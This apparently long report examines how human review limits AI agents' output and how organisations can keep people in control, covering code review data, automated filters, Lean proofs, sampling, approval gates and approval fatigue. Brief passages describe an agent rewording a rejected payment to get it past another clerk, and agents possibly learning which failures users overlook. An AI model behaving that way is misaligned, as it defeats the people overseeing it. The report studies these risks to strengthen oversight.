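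The evidence offered for the model is indirect. Liang cites a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19 per cent slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The model can explain this if many of the decisions in their tasks were novel, but nobody measured the share that were, and almost any result would fit the model for some share. The tools also date from early 2025, and METR's follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

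In practice, the amount of human effort each decision takes probably matters more than whether total effort grows exactly in proportion to the number of decisions. Reducing the effort per decision from 1 unit to 0.1 lets the same people handle ten times as many decisions, a change they would notice long before any departure from proportional growth.

### Idle agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents had overtaken people in hours worked only in March. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

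Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 per cent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

How informative the 80 per cent figure is depends on whether it includes the hours when nobody is at work. An agent that works for four hours during the day, waits one hour for answers and then waits fifteen more overnight is idle for 16 of 20 hours, or 80 per cent. Without the overnight wait, it is idle for one of five hours, or 20 per cent.

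Agents can also spend most of the day idle without reducing the company's output. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. One person can keep three such agents going, because two work while the person attends to the third. Together they complete one round of work every 5 minutes. If the person runs ten agents instead, each has to wait its turn, and a full cycle takes 50 minutes. Each agent works for only 10 of those minutes, so it is idle 80 per cent of the time. The group still completes one round every 5 minutes.

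An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee because it does no computing while it waits. The wait matters when somebody needs the result or when the situation changes in the meantime, such as when a colleague edits the same file. A person who returns to a session after several hours also takes some time to remember what it was for. In the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Hochstein (2026) observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

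The figures on reading are better evidence that attention is scarce. Hochstein gives the hours an employee would need to read one week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would see about 2 per cent of the output. Much of the rest may be intermediate text that nobody needs, but checking code properly takes longer than reading it at that speed.

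Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Some have set up agents to sort other agents' requests or review their output. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions, and reached 29 per cent in the infrastructure group. These figures measure shares of sessions, not of working time. The median employee's time in meetings rose by 20 per cent in a year, though the company also grew quickly.

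At Anthropic, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, while contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. If people's hours and the content of each unit had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would imply that at most 20 per cent of the work on a commit was still done at the old pace, compared with at most 71 per cent of the work on a hire. That fits the jobs, since a recruiter still has to talk to candidates. But a commit can be any size, and more commits do not necessarily mean more finished software. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the results, since it sells the AI agents its staff used and was preparing to offer shares to the public, and few other workplaces use such agents as heavily.

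### Code review under a productivity target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

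Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' main estimate of the increase linked to AI is smaller, a factor of 1.46. They compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain. There was little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

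The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests with at least one human comment also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

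The absolute number of pull requests that received comments rose about 1.7 times, assuming that 21 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large received them. This was slightly more than the increase in reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month both before and after, but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests afterwards. A reviewer can approve silently after a careful reading, but a doubling with no increase in comments per reviewer suggests that many of these approvals did not follow one.

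Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged very slightly faster on average than people's. The two results are compatible because the second study compares averages, and it suggests that agents' pull requests may merge faster because they are narrower and simpler. Both studies found that AI-written pull requests generally attracted more comments.

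*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey, also suggests that human review declines as automation grows. It examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests throughout the period. The median rate for pull requests with traces of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in a constant set of active projects. Fleet operators evidently had less of their code reviewed even before agents came into use.

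The decline in review has done no visible harm at He and colleagues' company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary. But these measures cover only a short period and miss unnoticed defects and code that has become harder to maintain. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company, with its unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects, as an upper bound on what others should expect.

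Extra code may also be delayed at later stages. Liang cites 2025 data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. The developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster.

### Human ability or the organisation of work

"Human attention is the bottleneck" can mean that people cannot take in any more, or that their employer sends too much work through too few people at the wrong moments. No one could do the 424 hours of reading, but an organisation made one engineer responsible for that much output, or let it happen.

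Three commented reviews a month is far fewer than a person can read. The reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study had other work, and the company had announced a target that counted merged pull requests but gave no credit for reviewing them. Priorities are therefore a more likely explanation than exhaustion, though the data cannot separate the two. The gain from AI was also about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, compared with 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, in older ones. Reviewers' reading speed is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

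Some of the load at Anthropic likewise comes from how the agents ask for help. An engineer in the study complained that agents make trivial and serious requests with the same urgency, like children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. The engineer has to interrupt other work to find out which kind of request it is. Hochstein attributes this to machines lacking a model of what the people around them are doing, a problem automation researchers described over twenty years ago.

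Reorganising has limits too, and Liang's model of teams illustrates one. With n people sharing a task, the time to finish it is

T = cE / n + (β + γτ)n

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the time spent coordinating with each colleague, and γτ is the time spent fitting that colleague's output together with one's own, which rises with the speed τ of the agents. With Liang's numbers and a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that work ten times as fast and cut c to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. Labour falls by nine tenths, from 10,000 units to about 1,000, but calendar time falls by less than half because each person has far more of their colleagues' work to absorb. The numbers are invented, and better tools for combining work would change them, but they show how AI can cut a company's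 labour costs much more than it shortens its projects.

Human ability limits the system most firmly when one person has to understand the result of one step before specifying the next. A research leader who must understand one experiment before choosing another cannot split that work with a colleague, and extra staff would first need time to learn what the leader already knows. Liang applies this to the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If a tenth of scientific work consists of insights that depend on one another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold, so the century of progress would take at least ten years. Five years would require that share to be at most a twentieth, unless the insights also came faster.

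Code review is different because separate people can review separate changes. The company that He and colleagues describe could find out which limit it has reached by counting reviews with comments towards its target and giving reviewers time to write them. If the median reviewer then wrote ten a month instead of three, with no loss of quality, the earlier limit came from how the company organised the work.

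## Reducing the amount people must check

If giving reviewers more time is not enough, an organisation can give them less to check. Machines can discard bad outputs or prove good ones correct. People can check a sample instead of everything, limit how much work comes in, postpone checks that nothing depends on yet, or ask for outputs that are quicker to check. Each of these methods either lets errors through or loses something useful.

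### Filtering out bad candidates

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 candidate solutions to hard problems, of which 10 are valid. A filter rejects 95 per cent of the invalid candidates and 10 per cent of the valid ones. That leaves about 50 invalid and 9 valid candidates, so people read about 59 instead of 1,000 and lose one valid result. In 20 hours, they could spend about 20 minutes on each candidate instead of 72 seconds.

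A stricter filter leaves people less to read but usually rejects more valid solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes one-sided verification, which sets a limit on the share of valid solutions that a filter may reject, then looks for the filter that rejects the most invalid ones within that limit. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, because if only 10 of 1,000 candidates were valid, a filter that rejected every candidate would be right 99 per cent of the time.

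The number of candidates people read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

where p is the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of invalid ones the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones it rejects. In the example this is 6.5. A filter with r at 99 per cent and f at 40 per cent would reduce it to about 2.7, but would lose four of the ten valid results.

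OSVerify, the method that Nie and colleagues tested, uses a language model in two roles. A proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists anything that might be an error. A validator then considers each proposed error separately and labels it imaginary, minor or serious. The validator labels each error 16 times, and the software rejects the solution if enough of any one error's labels are "serious".

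The method relies on a specific objection being easier to judge than a whole solution. On research problems, the same model ranked an invalid solution above a valid one 68 per cent of the time, but ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90 per cent of the time. (Another AI model decided which errors counted as serious, so the second figure is less certain.)

The researchers compared OSVerify with a simpler filter that asks the model 16 times whether the whole solution is right. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems that a machine cannot reliably solve. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each filter rejected using gpt-oss-120b, when allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones.

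| Test set | Valid / invalid solutions | Simple voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 / 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 / 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 / 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify left people 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did. After the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors, the reduction was 57 per cent.

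Even the best version let through 38 per cent of the invalid solutions to research problems, which are the closest to real use. At that rate, people in the opening example would have to read about 375 invalid candidates instead of 50. The true loss rate for valid solutions may also exceed the 5 per cent limit, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, and only 35 of the research solutions were valid. The limit allows one loss among those 35, which is compatible with a true loss rate of about 13 per cent. In a separate check, they set the threshold using 100 other competition solutions, and OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones.

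People still make mistakes when they have less to check. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions that expert annotators had passed were invalid.

They also tried OSVerify, with stronger models, on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction. Paired with a problem-solving agent, it also helped prove three open conjectures in a branch of number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs. These cases show that the method can find real errors in current research, but not how much reading it saves, because the researchers don't report how many false alarms it raised or how many candidates experts had to read.

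A filter's mistakes are hard to find because nobody reads what it rejects. In the opening example, a random check of 60 of the 941 rejected candidates would have about a 6 per cent chance of including the wrongly rejected one. A better test is to mix known valid solutions into the candidates and count how many the filter rejects.

### Checkers that share the producer's errors

A machine checker is useful only if it catches errors that the producer missed. Suppose the producer gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and the checker accepts every wrong answer that it would have given itself but catches 80 per cent of the others. If the checker shares none of the producer's errors, 20 wrong answers get through. If it is a near-copy of the producer and shares 70 of the errors, it catches only 24 of the remaining 30, and 76 get through.

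The checker may do more harm than good if people stop reading the answers it approves. If they would have caught half of the 100 errors themselves, 76 errors now get through instead of 50.

Running the same checker more times does not solve this. When Nie and colleagues increased the simple filter from 16 votes to 64, the share of invalid Putnam solutions it rejected went from 41 to 40 per cent. More votes measure the model's typical verdict more precisely, but that verdict may be wrong.

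A different procedure can help even when the models are similar. OSVerify found a mistake in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI models had missed. This is a single case, and one of OSVerify's developers was also an author of the number theory paper. But it fits the benchmark results, where searching a solution part by part worked better than judging it whole.

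### Formal proof

The most independent kind of checker is a program that doesn't use a language model, such as the proof assistant Lean. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. People no longer have to check the steps, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

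The Equational Theories Project (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work this can save. It concerned 4,694 simple laws that an operation on two things might obey, such as the commutative law, under which the order of the two does not matter. For every pair of laws, the participants had to establish whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second.

Averaging, for example, shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The order of two numbers does not affect their average, but the grouping of three numbers can affect the result. Averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

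There were 22,028,942 such questions, and checking the answers by hand at one minute each would take one person more than 180 working years. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had used human moderators to review and combine contributions, which would have been impossible at this scale. This project instead required formal contributions in Lean, so a proof from an unknown volunteer needed no more checking than one from an expert.

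Machines did most of the proving. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and shortcuts of this kind reduced about 8.2 million true implications to 10,657 that needed a direct proof. Automated provers could prove these quickly. People proposed lines of attack, supervised some of the searches, rewrote machine proofs so others could understand them, and worked on about two dozen cases that needed special constructions. The hardest of these cases took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

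People had little left to check because all 22 million statements have the same form. Someone who has checked how the project writes its laws and how it writes "implies" does not have to read each statement.

Most mathematics is less uniform, but the saving can still be large. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, people checking the translation into Lean have to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. They also have to understand the definitions behind those statements, which can differ from what they expect. For example, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, because it defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, not −2. The proof is sound, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would misunderstand what it proves.

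The same model can write both the formal statement and its proof. If it misreads the original problem, it may formalize that misreading in Lean and then correctly prove the wrong theorem. The proof assistant cannot detect this error because it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

A formal proof also can't establish that a result is new or important. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the maintainer of the problem list didn't know about. Lean would have accepted correct proofs from those papers too.

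### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems given to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

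The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. A person can easily overlook a sign error in a long calculation, but a proof assistant would reject the step.

If a manuscript's result has been formalised, a mathematician only has to check that the statement matches the problem and judge whether the result is new and interesting. For the other manuscripts, someone also has to check every step of the proof. If each family counts as one main result, about 216 results still need this full check, which would take one expert more than four years at a week each.

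Even choosing what to read takes time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, of which only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the majority that haven't been formalised. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

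Few outputs outside mathematics and software have a formal statement to prove. For example, nobody can state in Lean what it means for a diagnosis to be right for a particular patient.

### Checking a random sample

Where neither a filter nor a proof is good enough, people can check a random sample. If a share q of outputs are faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one fault is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

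If 1 per cent of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty output (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If a careful check of such a sample finds no faults, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. For a fault rate of q, the sample needed for the same chance is about 3 / q, almost regardless of how many outputs there are.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 60 per cent, the chance of finding one in the sample of 300 falls to about 84 per cent, and they would need to check about 500 outputs to bring it back to 95 per cent. An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many they find.

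Checking a sample also leaves most faults in place. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain about three, and the other 97 will be released unless someone acts on the result. Sampling is most useful when it leads to a decision about the whole batch, such as holding it back or correcting the instruction that caused the faults.

The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare, severe faults. If only one of the 10,000 outputs would seriously harm somebody, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. A 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that rare requires about 30,000 checks. A system could therefore show no faults in a sample of 300 and still cause serious harm every few weeks.

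Knowing where severe faults are likely to occur helps more than a bigger sample. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 outputs recommend a drug dose. Reviewers could read all 200 and use the remaining 100 checks on a random sample of the other outputs. They would see any dangerous dose, and if 1 per cent of the other outputs are faulty, they would still have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one ordinary fault. But they would be no better at finding severe faults of a kind nobody had expected, which only the random checks might catch.

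### Limiting what comes in

An institution can also limit how much it accepts for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. If the reviewing work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years (log 2 / log 1.3). Slowing that growth has a more lasting effect.

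Counting submissions is not enough, because people who are allowed only two will make each one longer. Naito's score for the burden of a submission therefore uses several features that software can count without judging the content, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. It divides each count by the usual count in that field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results together. An application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

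The institution then caps the total hours its reviewers work, for example at 100 a week, and carries over unfinished reviews. Submitters who exceed their allowance or the permitted score face an extra burden for each submission. In Naito's illustration, they must wait at an office that checks their identity. With a base wait of two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Naito does not recommend adopting this as it stands, because it would be especially hard on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

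People will also adapt to whatever the score counts. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In Naito's simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. Nobody has tested the design in practice, and the advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years.

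A limit that ignores content keeps out good work as well as bad. If people have time for 59 of the 1,000 candidates in the opening example and choose them at random, they will find 0.6 valid results on average, compared with 9 after the filter. However, submitters would not choose at random, because someone who may send only 59 has a reason to check the candidates first. This moves some of the checking to whoever produced them. Townsend's suggestion that OpenAI announce its verified manuscripts first would have had a similar effect without a formal limit.

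### Keeping track of unchecked work

Some checks can safely wait. A researcher who asks an AI system for twenty possible explanations does not need to verify all of them before choosing two to investigate. The danger starts when other work is built on an unchecked idea. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking still outstanding when this happens. An unchecked claim may well be true, but nobody yet has adequate grounds for relying on it.

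One proposal is for the team to keep a map of the project that links its questions, claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes. Each entry records whether a person or a machine contributed it, who has checked it and when, and what depends on it. Before an important decision, the team checks the entries that the decision relies on, or a named person explicitly accepts the risk of leaving them unchecked.

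If a project has 40 unchecked claims and the next experiment depends on six, the team can check those six now. The rest may never need checking if the project abandons them. A map of which claims depend on which also limits the work after a mistake. When OpenAI's sign error came to light, only the manuscripts that used the faulty argument needed attention, and such a map can identify them without a search through all 722.

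The total number of unchecked entries is a crude measure of the debt. Celik and Al-Hashimi also suggest recording how long each entry has gone unchecked, how serious an error in it would be, and how many steps depend on that entry. An assumption that thirty later claims depend on should be checked before ten claims that support nothing.

The proposal is untested, and the map takes work to maintain. AI agents could draft and update it, but people would then have to check that the agents had recorded the links correctly. A tick beside a claim doesn't show how carefully anyone read it, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

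### Outputs that are easy to check

The way a machine presents its work can reduce the time each check takes. In the 1,000-question service, the experts take 6 minutes to check each answer. If each answer came with the exact passage it relied on, and this cut the time to 4 minutes, they could check 240 answers a day instead of 160.

OSVerify's error reports reduce how much an expert must check. The proposer has to quote the exact words that contain the supposed error, explain why they are wrong, and trace how the error undermines the conclusion. The expert can then judge that one step. A vague report, such as "the argument seems weak in the middle", would leave the expert to repeat the whole search.

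For work with many steps, the system has to collect this evidence as it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who sees a short code change that has passed its tests, but who may not know whether the tests covered the behaviour that changed or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. In a large company, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole codebase, so this information is missing unless it was recorded.

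Provenance is a record of where each part of an output came from. A useful record might include the source and its date, the model version, the tools the model used and the tests it ran. It can keep a reviewer from counting the same evidence twice. If three agents recommend the same supplier and the record shows that all three relied on one press release, the reviewer has only one source to check and can treat the recommendations as one piece of evidence.

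Attached evidence can also mislead. Someone has to read a cited source to know whether it supports the claim, and physicians in the dermatology study often abandoned right answers when a citation appeared to support a wrong one. It is safer to show the quoted passage with the sentences around it, and any contrary evidence the machine found.

Evidence for each statement in an output does not show what the output left out. A contract summary can cite the correct clause for every sentence but omit the penalty for late delivery. The machine can make omissions easier to notice by listing the topics it looked for, the sections it read and the questions it could not answer. If penalties are not on the list of topics, a lawyer knows to check the contract for them.

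## Keeping people in control

Control takes more than good checking. A lawyer may notice that a contract summary omits the penalty for late delivery, but this makes no difference if the software sends the contract to the client at noon whatever she does. Philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers have all tried to state what else control requires.

### What control requires

"Meaningful human control" became a principle in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Many governments and campaigners endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required of designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person present isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to change what happens.

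They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts changed so that those people would want a different action, the system would have to act differently. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

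Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and recognise that others may justly blame them for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers, but assume that the commander is responsible for deciding where to use it. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both conditions, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it.

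Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of decision. If a manager sets a rule in March that bars an agent from paying unknown suppliers, the manager still controls the agent's payments in June. Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is to blame for the result.

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and everyone around it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that one overseer needs to meet to reduce risk. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose that action and carry it out, which includes sustaining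 attention. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

On their account, a person is morally responsible for the outcome if and only if they meet the first three conditions. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem.

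### A nominal approver

A hypothetical clerk approves an agent's proposed payments to suppliers. She handles 480 a day, or one a minute, and her manager counts approvals per hour. Her screen shows the supplier, the amount and a one-line reason. If she rejects a payment, she has to file a report. The agent then rewords its reason and sends the request to one of her colleagues, who usually approves it.

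Her power to reject payments is a "pseudo-option", Sterz and colleagues' term for an option that only seems to make a difference. She has no access to the invoice or the contract, so she can't tell whether the agent is paying the same bill twice. Eight hours of near-identical screens undermine her self-control, because few people could attend to them properly for that long. Her intentions are under pressure because her target rewards speed and she must write a report for each rejection. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to justify overrides can discourage people from making them. Although her name is on every payment, she therefore falls short on every condition.

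Someone other than the clerk may still meet the tracing condition. If the finance director knows how often the agent makes mistakes, set the rules it works under and accepts responsibility for the results, then the director, rather than the clerk, controls the payments.

Improving one condition alone would do little to help the clerk. The contract is of no use to her if she has only a minute to read it. If she received 60 payments a day, she would have eight minutes for each. The company could also give her the documents, make her rejections final and stop counting approvals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design in this way, and suggests that work people find meaningful could also make fitting intentions more likely.

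Naming someone as responsible for a decision may not make them feel responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

### Gates, limits and stops

An approval gate is only one way to give people control, and the alternatives suit different kinds of decision.

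| Means | What the person does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Permits an action before it happens | Irreversible actions, if there are few | Delay and routine approval |
| Spending or permission limit | Sets bounds in advance | Fast actions | Allows any harm within the bounds |
| Reversible action | Undoes the action afterwards | Frequent actions that are cheap to undo | Someone has to notice in time |
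| Interruption | Watches and stops the work | Tasks slow enough to follow | Needs continuous attention |
| Scheduled checkpoint | Reviews each completed stage | Long tasks with natural stages | Errors build up between stages |
| Escalation to a named person | Decides an unusual case | Rare decisions | Something has to recognise the case |

Some of these are too slow for fast agents. If an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have taken another 15 actions by then. A limit set beforehand works immediately, but limiting each purchase is not enough. At that speed, an agent allowed to spend up to $200 at a time could spend $360,000 in an hour, whereas a daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after ten $200 purchases.

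For irreversible actions, a gate is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss it would cause, d the share of wrong actions that the approver stops, and u the share of the loss that undoing the action later would recover. The expected benefit of checking one action is

p × d × L × (1 − u)

If one payment in 500 is wrong, a wrong payment costs $2,000 and the approver stops 60 per cent of wrong payments, each check of an irreversible payment is worth $2.40, which justifies a check that costs $2. If the company could recover 90 per cent of the money afterwards, the check would be worth only 24 cents. Designers can therefore replace some checks by making the action reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or archiving files instead of deleting them.

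Rare decisions call for escalation. Nobody can watch attentively for a case that comes up twice a year, and a gate on every action would hide that case among thousands of ordinary ones. Escalation avoids both problems if the person who receives the case has the authority to decide, enough time, and a deputy for holidays. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute for that person because each reader may assume that someone else will deal with the message. A fixed trigger, such as the first payment to a new country, is safer than relying on the agent to notice that a case is unusual.

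Some decisions are too fast and too final for any of these measures to work at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots normally defer in a split-second emergency. The pilots' responsibility therefore begins earlier, with checking that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and they rely on designers and inspectors to have made that check possible. The most important human decision is whether to let the machine act alone in such situations.

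Most systems need a mixture of levels of human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting the level by the stakes. For routine work, people would be "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. They would approve individual decisions only above a certain value or when the decisions affect vulnerable people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly ties human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That reliability has to be shown on the kind of action the agent will be allowed to take without approval, because even 300 small payments without a fault are little evidence of how it will handle large ones.

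### Why repeated approvals lose value

In the formula for the benefit of a check, d is unlikely to stay at 60 per cent all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests from an agent stop looking closely at what they approve. These people are usually supervising the agent while trying to get their own work done with it. When decisions become routine, people start to think quickly and out of habit, and they don't easily switch back to careful analysis when an unusual request arrives.

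Older research on automation supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Parasuraman and Riley (1997) as showing that people who monitor machines become less vigilant over time. The radiologists who found a smaller share of positives towards the end of 100 mammogram readings had a similar task, although they examined every image themselves.

As well as getting tired, people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks when a system is reliable. If nothing bad follows, they may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness", a term that Sterz and colleagues adopt. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. A person who approves 100 requests without reading them has a 61 per cent chance of approving nothing harmful (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If the agent improves until only one request in 2,000 is harmful, that chance rises to 95 per cent, and the approver learns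 from experience to see reading as a waste of time.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train or evaluate an agent partly by whether users approve of its work. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which then get even less scrutiny. An agent might also learn which failures its users are unlikely to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

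Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", through lost skill as well as lost attention. Their position paper draws its evidence mostly from research on other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' own accounts. None of it measures how many harmful requests the same approvers miss over months. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way.

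One proposed remedy is to ask people for approval less often. An engineer with an hour for 200 requests has 18 seconds for each. If fixed rules settle 180 of them, she has three minutes for each of the other 20. An agent can also finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit. At important moments, the software could ask the reviewer what assumption their approval rests on. Employers can schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and avoid having people approve work they benefit from. Nobody has tested all these measures together on agents, and the fixed rules can also be wrong.

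### How experienced users supervise an agent

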